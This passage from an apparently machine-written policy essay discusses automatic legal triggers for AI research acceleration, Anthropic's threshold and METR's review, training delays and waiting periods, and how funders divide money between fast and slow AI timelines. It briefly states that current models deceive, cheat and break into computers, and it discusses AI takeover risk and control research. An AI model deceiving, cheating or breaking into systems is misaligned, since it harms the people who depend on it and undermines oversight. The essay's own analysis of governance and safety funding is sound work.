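| 1.5 times | 28% | 10.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 times | 7% | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| 3 times | under 1% | 4.4 | 1.4 |

If ideas got harder to find in the same proportion but everything responded half as strongly, the periods before the tenfold pace would be almost twice as long. Even then, a legislature couldn't count on passing a law after the alarm, so the response has to already be law.

One way to handle the trade-off is to attach a different response to each threshold. A reading of 1.5 could trigger weekly reports and the hiring of more evaluators, which do little harm if the alarm is false. A reading of 2 could start a waiting period before companies use new models in research. Limits on the computing power used for automated research could wait for a reading of 3, or for two consecutive readings above 2.5. Each response should start automatically unless a named official stops it and publicly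 explains why, because otherwise progress would continue while people debated how to respond.

If a limit works, the pace of progress falls below the threshold that triggered it, but lifting the limit could bring the acceleration straight back. The decision to lift it should therefore depend on something other than speed, such as evaluators finding that the company can monitor its automated researchers reliably. The law could also make each limit expire after six months unless the government justified it again, which would make it harder to keep emergency powers indefinitely.

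### Anthropic's threshold

The nearest existing thing to such a trigger is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches it when two conditions hold:

- the company observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI was contributing much to AI research;
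- AI's automation of that research is a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The definition is sensible because it counts acceleration that the company expects as well as acceleration it has seen, and it doesn't require proof that AI is the cause or that research is fully automated. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic's previous risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI did all of it. METR agreed then that the risk was very low, but thought the report didn't give enough evidence to show it.

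In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, as Brinsa notes. METR reviewed that judgement in November with access to the private version of the report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The same week, Cotra noted that Anthropic had written in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold's definition. Cotra read METR's results as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

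Within three months, the published answers were "not yet", "plausibly in July", "perhaps imminently" and "yes". They differ partly because they use different baselines. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the August report compared the pace of Anthropic's research with what it would be without AI, whereas the policy compares progress with an earlier period. By METR's central figures, the pace is now twice what it was in the earlier period and would be 1.2 times without AI, so AI has multiplied it by about 1.7. Anthropic is therefore still below a factor of two by the August report's comparison, but has reached it by the policy's.

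The choice of earlier period also matters. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, but METR used an average from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa notes that part of that period was relatively slow for Anthropic. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% above the average, METR's main benchmark estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR's other methods already gave a wide range.

A company can therefore deny in good faith that it has crossed the threshold, and outsiders can't show that it is wrong. The more burdensome the response, the more reason the company has to favour the calculation that gives 1.9 over the one that gives 2. The company can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among its policy changes. The update may have been an improvement, but a company shouldn't edit the rules it has to follow.

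The dispute also took time. METR's review appeared 113 days after 15 July. At twice the old pace, that is enough time for progress that used to take more than seven months.

Better drafting would remove some of the ambiguity. A law could fix the benchmarks, the earlier period and the formula in advance, and name the body that decides. It could also put the burden of proof on the company, so that the response begins unless evaluators can rule out that the threshold has been crossed. With errors as large as those in the table, a reading of 1.4 wouldn't rule out a true pace of 2. Putting the burden on the company would therefore cause many false alarms, so it only suits a mild response.

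### What voluntary delays achieve

Companies can also slow down without waiting for a law or a trigger. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models, and had therefore delayed the next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident or suspected incident prompted the delay, according to the announcement, as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei would postpone the run further if necessary.

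The other step is experimental. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require all frontier companies to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let an agency extend the wait.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these steps would do. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

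| Step | Median delay, according to Lifland | Delay to superintelligence, according to Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | see next row | 126 days |
| 60-to-90-day wait | about 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work | not estimated |

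The training delay achieves so little because other research continues. Researchers can still run experiments, improve existing models, and use the chips reserved for the big run on other projects. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of ten to turn three days into a month. The training delay is useful mainly for what Anthropic does with the six weeks. A reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety and alignment, which could matter more than the date of one training run.

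A waiting period does more because it acts on the feedback loop itself, delaying researchers' use of each new model. Its effect grows as progress speeds up. At twice the old pace, a 60-day wait leaves researchers using a model that trails the best one by about four months of progress at the old pace. At ten times the old pace, the gap is 20 months. A 60-day wait doesn't stop the acceleration, because researchers can still use the previous model.

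These estimates come from the same model, so they aren't independent evidence. That model also gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR found in November. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the wait would apply to every small improvement. A company that could call an update too minor to require the wait would lose much less time.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the new commitments to slowing to 85 km/h. In Häggström's illustration, there are six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off, so six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. If the danger is as close as Häggström thinks, 84 days is clearly too little.

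The better defence of the 14-day wait is that somebody has to try the method before a legislature can require it. A trial could show whether staff can keep a new model out of capabilities research, and whether evaluators can check that they do. Amodei also hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. That may work for publishing a risk report, but it is less likely to work for slowing down, because a company that slows down loses revenue and possibly its lead.

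### Who should slow down, and should anyone?

The lead over competitors limits how long each kind of pacing can last. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic leads its rivals by three months, a delay that actually sets it back six weeks uses up half the lead. If the delay were longer than the lead, another company would reach the dangerous capabilities first, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

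National rules avoid that problem by slowing all American companies together. Companies would find it hard to agree to slow down on their own because, as Amodei notes, some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. A law could require them to slow down, and could let an agency block dangerous internal training as well as commercial releases. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure to prevent secretive and arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports giving an agency this power but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so weak. He prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would be easier to check, but it would work well only if automated researchers needed large experiments.

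A weak national law could also do harm by overriding stronger state laws. Amodei now says that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, which states could exceed in most areas. But a draft Anthropic bill that leaked in the autumn would have overridden a lot of state law, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that the bill wasn't clearly better than passing nothing.

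Even a good national law could delay AI development by at most six to twelve months before Chinese companies caught up. In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By those figures, one country can't gain that much time unless it also slows its rivals, for example by restricting chip exports. Gould and Bostock add that a 60-day wait wouldn't gain a year either. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an international agreement.

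The case against slowing down starts from the same figures. If China didn't agree to pause too, a long American pause could give an authoritarian government the lead, which is one reason Amodei rejects a pause. This is a strong objection to a year-long pause, but not to a delay of a few weeks. The objection is also weaker if Chinese companies mostly copy American advances, because they would then slow down too.

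Delay also leads to deaths that AI could have prevented. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If AI would otherwise cure a disease that kills a million people a year, delaying the cure by 126 days would lead to about 345,000 deaths. To save as many lives in expectation, the delay would have to lower the chance of a disaster that killed 35 million people by about one percentage point. Whether people find that plausible will depend on how much progress they expect safety researchers to make in the extra time.

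A pause would be more useful now than in 2023, when the best objection was that researchers would have little to do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because models were too weak to show the problems that matter. Today's models deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can study those failures directly. But the extra time helps only if companies use it for safety, so a law that slowed capabilities research without checking where the freed staff and chips went might achieve very little.

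The danger of abuse is harder to dismiss, because a government that can set the pace for every company could use that power to favour one of them. Clear thresholds, independent measurement and expiry dates reduce this danger but don't remove it. They also help answer the objection that the fast scenario may never happen. A pause imposes the same burden whether or not progress would have accelerated, but a limit of three times the old pace imposes almost none if progress never gets that fast.

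For now, the evidence supports a waiting period better than a full pause. METR's central estimate is just high enough to justify a mild response, and well short of what would justify stopping research that may still save many lives. Lifland disagrees, and would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations then failed, Lifland would restart research as slowly as possible without losing to China. That plan makes sense for someone who thinks the danger is close and an agreement is achievable. But if the American lead is only six months, six months of talks could use it up.

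Governments can start working on an agreement before they pause. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Chan and colleagues also suggest sharing early-warning indicators and funding research on how to verify an agreement. If each government could check the other's figures, each could promise a limit that takes effect only when the other's does, so neither would have to slow down alone.

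## How should money and effort be divided between fast and slow scenarios?

Treaty inspectors, secure data centres and emergency plans all need money and people long before anyone knows whether AI progress will accelerate. A funder usually can't spend the same money on both the fast and slow scenarios. The right share of the budget for each scenario depends on both its probability and how much good the money would do there.

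### Probability times usefulness

The next dollar should go to the scenario where probability times the good that dollar would do is highest. Suppose the fast scenario has a 30% chance and money does twice as much good there as in the slow one, perhaps because fewer people are preparing for it. If each dollar did as much good as the last, the whole budget would go to the slow scenario, because 0.7 × 1 is more than 0.3 × 2.

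In practice, funders pay for the best projects first and find that later ones do less good. A simple way to represent this is to assume that each doubling of spending does the same amount of good. If *p* is the probability of the fast scenario and *m* is how many times as much good money does there, then:

share for the fast scenario = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.3 and *m* at 2, this is 0.6/1.3, or about 46%.

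Projects that finish after the acceleration do little good, so *m* has to be multiplied by the chance that a project finishes in time. In the table, money spent on projects that finish in time is assumed to do twice as much good in the fast scenario as in the slow one.

| Probability of the fast scenario | Share if the projects will finish in time | Share if they have a 50% chance | Share if they have a 25% chance |
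|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 26% | 15% | 8% |
| 30% | 46% | 30% | 18% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 33% |

A funder whose projects belong in the right-hand column should look for quicker ones before giving up on the fast scenario.

The split does not need to be exact. If a funder divides the budget using a probability of 30% when the right one was 15% or 50%, the mistake does about as much harm as losing 8% of the budget. Putting everything on one scenario is much riskier because it leaves nothing for the other.

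The formula applies to everyone's combined spending. If other funders have already put $60 million into the fast scenario and $40 million into the slow one, someone with another $10 million should spend all of it on the slow one, because the fast scenario's 46% share of $110 million is only $51 million. According to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord thinks that people already working on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and begun to bet on an early date, while the rest of the world does far too little to prepare for one. A government, whose ordinary budget already assumes that life will go on much as before, should therefore favour the fast scenario when it spends additional money. A foundation that specialises in AI may need to favour the slow one.

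### What pays off, and when

The next table compares seven investments, assuming the fast scenario arrives within about two years. The times and values are rough judgements.

| Investment | Time to payoff | Value in the fast scenario | Value in the slow scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement of AI research | Months | High: it gives the warning | Moderate: it shows what is limiting progress |
| Safety research that AI can help carry out | Months to a few years | High, if companies use the results | Moderate: better AI may do it more cheaply later |
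| Computer security | Months for software fixes, years for secure data centres | High: it makes models harder to steal and systems harder for agents to break into | High: criminals attack the same systems |
| Vaccine manufacturing | Several years for a new factory | Low, unless the factory already exists | High: natural pandemics will come anyway |
| Trained officials | One to three years | High for those already in post | High |
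| New institutions | Three years or more | Low, unless they start small inside an existing agency | High |
| Power and data centres | Years for power, months for chips | High for the owner, but they may also speed up the danger | Uncertain: demand may not come |

Measurement, computer security and trained officials are useful in both scenarios, which gives them a large advantage over specialised projects. In the example with a 30% chance, if both scenarios have had equal funding so far, a project that helps in both beats a specialised one as long as it does at least 54% as much good in each scenario as a project designed for that scenario. Measurement is also cheap because companies already have much of the data.

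When a project would take too long to help in a fast scenario, there may be a quicker alternative. A government that starts building a vaccine factory today will probably be too late for an acceleration in 2027, but it could pay an existing manufacturer to keep a spare production line ready. Chan and colleagues also suggest *advance market commitments*, in which a government promises to buy a product if somebody develops it. The promise costs little if nobody does, so it suits a budget that has to cover both scenarios, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to build a factory.

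New institutions have a similar problem, because they have to earn trust as well as hire people. *We need unhobbled donors*, an appeal to philanthropists, says that organisations ideally have years to build a record that policymakers, the media and AI companies will respect. Starting with five people inside an existing agency is usually better than waiting for a law that creates an agency of 500.

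An AI company can move chips from one use to another within days, so it has less need to reserve computing power for the fast scenario than to hire experienced safety researchers before the acceleration begins. It also has to pay for security before its models become valuable enough for a foreign government to steal.

### Should funders concentrate on short timelines?

Funders disagree about how much to favour short timelines, meaning early dates for AI to transform the world. Concentrating on an early date is attractive because the work is more neglected. It is also easier to plan for, since today's leading companies and methods will probably still be the ones that matter. A researcher who prepares for 2027 and is wrong can usually move on to other problems in 2028.

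Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares a strategy's expected impact, or *leverage*, in worlds where AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The comparison doesn't account for how likely each world is. The paper's main addition to the usual argument is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Two researchers estimated the value of that future. One rated it 29% higher in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, and the other 54% higher, because they feared that a sudden acceleration would let a handful of people seize power. But both valued the 2045 world less than the 2035 one, mainly because they expected China's authoritarian government to have more influence by then.

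By those estimates, someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world should work on the 2027 world instead only if they could lower the risk there by about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two without time to train people, so they should focus on dates closer to 2035. Work on making the future better in other ways, such as preventing coups, may have its highest leverage even later.

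The distinction between money and people is convincing, but the numbers behind it are fragile. The researchers admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made the 2027 world look best. They also estimate only leverage, while the right division depends on the probability of each scenario too. If news such as METR's report on Anthropic raises the probability of an early date from 15% to 30%, the first table's share for the fast scenario rises from 26% to 46%, even if the leverage estimates stay the same.

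Ord makes the best case for slower projects. Founding a field, training students or writing a book may take five years or more to pay off. Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a five-year project kept 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. At a 50% chance, it would keep half, so it would have to be twice as good as a quick alternative to be worth choosing. That is possible, since the best option is often several times better than the second best. In 2009 Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined.

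Forethought reports that effective altruism, a movement that supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that continued for nine years, the movement would be 2.4 to 7.5 times its present size by 2035. Spending everything on preparing for 2027 would give up some of that growth.

Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety, is preparing for both fast and slow scenarios. Last year it set up a team to plan for transformative AI within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different possible arrival dates. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the totals.

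| Year | Technical AI safety, security and building the field | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | over $150 million so far |

In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI portfolio, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. The totals don't show how much is for short timelines, and Coefficient Giving thinks most of its work is worth doing even if timelines are long. The grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, whose estimates many other forecasters use.

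This funder is now held back by a shortage of staff to assess grants, rather than by money, so it has simplified its approvals. It agreed to give $10 million to a new institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. Faster decisions let the projects it funds start sooner, but they also leave less time to spot a bad idea.

The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's charitable arm, spreads its money more widely. It has committed at least $1 billion over a year to curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience and other programmes, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. OpenAI lists biosecurity and independent testing of models among the resilience programme's aims. Research on diseases would be worth funding in either scenario, though AI may do much of it more cheaply in the fast one.

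### Spend now, or save for cheaper labour?

Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson take that last point much further in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, arguing that most philanthropic money should be spent during an intelligence explosion, not before it. A donor who invests well until then might plausibly have 10 to 100 times as much to give. AI workers could also do jobs that charities now struggle to fill. A donor could put thousands of them to work on biodefence, computer security or neglected questions in ethics without first spending years building an organisation.

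According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill's draft suggested that a large donor might spend only about 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which runs a grantmaking platform, thinks the share should be 30% to 50%.

One argument against waiting to give is that other donors will also have more money. Suppose someone with $1 billion could provide half of all the funding in a field this year. If they wait until it grows tenfold, they will have $10 billion. But many future donors already own shares in AI companies, so their wealth will have grown tenfold too. If those donors are then giving $1 trillion a year, the $10 billion will be about 1% of the total.

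This argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that a donor's impact depends on their share of total funding. If AI labour can absorb almost any amount of money, $10 billion could still buy ten times as much research as $1 billion, whatever everyone else spends.

The more serious objection is that early work decides how the AI labour is used. People have to choose the questions, write tests that catch wrong answers, and persuade companies and governments to act on right ones. Manifund adds that donors learn by giving and that organisations need time to work out what to do. It also warns that leaving the job to future AI systems, when people may already have lost much of their influence, comes close to letting AI take over. Donors also can't buy the best AI labour if companies keep their newest models for themselves, or if chips are so scarce that other customers outbid charities.

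It makes sense for a donor to pay now for organisations, trained people and good tests, which take time to develop, and to save for routine experiments and software, which AI may make cheaper. If AI will make an experiment ten times cheaper in two years, a donor who waits can buy ten experiments for the price of one, so it is better to wait unless there is more than a 90% chance that the results would come too late. In practice the threshold is lower, because ten experiments are rarely ten times as useful as one. But a research group may take two years to become useful, so a donor who waits to fund one may not have it ready when AI progress accelerates. MacAskill accepts much of this, saying that money spent now so that donors can give more effectively later will often look best, but worries that philanthropy may depend on slow learning in the real world, which no amount of AI labour could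 speed up.

The new money expected from AI is another reason to start early. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of smaller donors, cites an estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy, and argues that there are too few organisations to use it. A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a new project runs a pilot. EA Funds and Manifund both want donors to give now partly so that they can distribute the money, but the shortage of organisations is still real. Coefficient Giving also thinks money is worth more to an organisation today than in two years.

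Formal models can include both the reasons to spend now and the reasons to wait. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* accounts for growing investments, diminishing returns and a "fire alarm" shortly before human-level AI, after which a donor would want to spend everything left. It concludes that "we should probably be spending more now".

A reserve is most useful when its owner has decided what conditions would justify spending it and what to spend it on. Governments need a cash reserve less than foundations do, because they can borrow quickly in an emergency. But they tend to lack permission to spend, so a legislature could approve emergency funds in advance and specify what would trigger their release. Small donors also have less reason to wait, because their gifts are too small to use up today's good opportunities.

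### Investing in the danger

A donor who holds a reserve could use *mission hedging*, which means investing in assets that gain value when the problem gets worse. Hillebrandt (2018), in *A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'*, suggests that a foundation trying to prevent climate change might buy shares in fossil fuel companies. If the world burns more fuel, the shares rise and the foundation has more money when it needs it. For AI risk, the obvious candidates are shares in AI companies and chipmakers.

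In a hypothetical example, a foundation has $100 million and the fast scenario has a 30% chance. An ordinary portfolio grows by 20% in either scenario. AI shares rise to 2.5 times their value in the fast scenario and halve in the slow one. Their expected gain is only 10%, so an ordinary investor would avoid them.

| Portfolio | Money in the fast scenario | Money in the slow scenario |
|---|---|---|
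| No AI shares | $120 million | $120 million |
| 29% in AI shares | $158 million | $100 million |
| Only AI shares | $250 million | $50 million |

If money does twice as much good in the fast scenario as in the slow one, and each doubling of it adds the same amount of good, the foundation's best choice is to hold about 29% in AI shares. Putting everything in AI shares would be worse than holding none. If money did equal good in both scenarios, the best choice would be to hold none.

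*A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* starts from the result that altruists should put some money into mission hedging and examines how much. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* applies the method to AI and finds that hedging usually looks worse than the best ordinary portfolio with some borrowing. Hedging does better if the assets are very volatile and closely follow AI progress.

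That second condition could fail when it matters most. A government might take control of the leading company, or competition might destroy its profits while AI progress continued. The shares might rise only after the important decisions had been made, or fall too sharply in a crisis for the foundation to sell them at a good price. According to *Most donors get risk wrong*, shares in chipmakers and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion in value in July 2026.

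Many donors already have too much of this hedge, because they got rich from AI and hold most of their wealth in one company. *When to diversify* cites the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, as a warning against depending on a single risky firm. If its fellow donors own Anthropic or OpenAI shares, a foundation can help the field more by holding something else. Owning the shares also gives a foundation a financial reason to oppose rules that would slow the company down, and its critics will notice that conflict of interest.

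Long-term investors without a mission can have a similar reason to hedge. A pension fund whose members might lose their jobs to AI could hold some AI shares to offset lower contributions. Spreading those shares across the industry would be wise, because slower AI progress would give today's leading companies more time to go bankrupt or fall behind.

### If the acceleration doesn't come

Preparing for the wrong scenario wastes the most money when the preparation has no other use. Buying chips too early is especially wasteful because they age quickly. According to 80,000 Hours, chips last four to six years, and the price of the same computing power falls about 20-fold in ten years. At that rate, a company that bought $10 billion of chips and had no use for them for two years could have waited and bought equivalent ones for about $5.5 billion. The unused chips would also be a third to halfway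 through their normal life.

Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, and other businesses may want them. An investor who is unsure about demand can secure a site and its power supply first and order chips as late as possible. The danger is that everyone else will want chips at the same time. Renting computing power avoids a large purchase, but someone still loses money if demand disappears. If a power company builds a plant for a data centre that never opens, its other customers may have to pay for it, so regulators should make the data centre's developer commit to a minimum payment before construction of the plant starts.

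Safety programmes can also be left short of money after they expand. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, is due to receive more than $70 million from Coefficient Giving over two years to expand. If AI progress stalled, AI shares would probably fall, and donors would have less to give just when their grantees needed to renew their funding. Organisations that have grown quickly should keep about a year's running costs in something other than AI shares. Funders can also give them longer grants, though this would make it harder for the funders to change direction.

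Ord expects that if years pass without the predicted transformation, people may dismiss the whole idea of AI risk, and those who warned of it may lose their influence. Governments can reduce that danger by justifying programmes with benefits that don't depend on when the transformation comes. Officials who learned to audit AI companies will still be useful if AI improves only slowly, and better computer security is worth having even without an intelligence explosion. A stockpile of medicine that expires unused is harder to defend, although the same is true of any insurance that goes unused.

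A stall might also be temporary. 80,000 Hours thinks it is quite likely that progress will continue after 2028, perhaps more slowly as computing power becomes harder to scale up, and that researchers will overcome the last bottlenecks in the 2030s. The acceleration would then begin in a world with more robots and perhaps more conflict. A government that had closed its programmes in 2030 because the acceleration hadn't begun would have to rebuild them, with the same long lead times. Keeping a small core of trained staff and up-to-date measurements in the meantime would cost far less.
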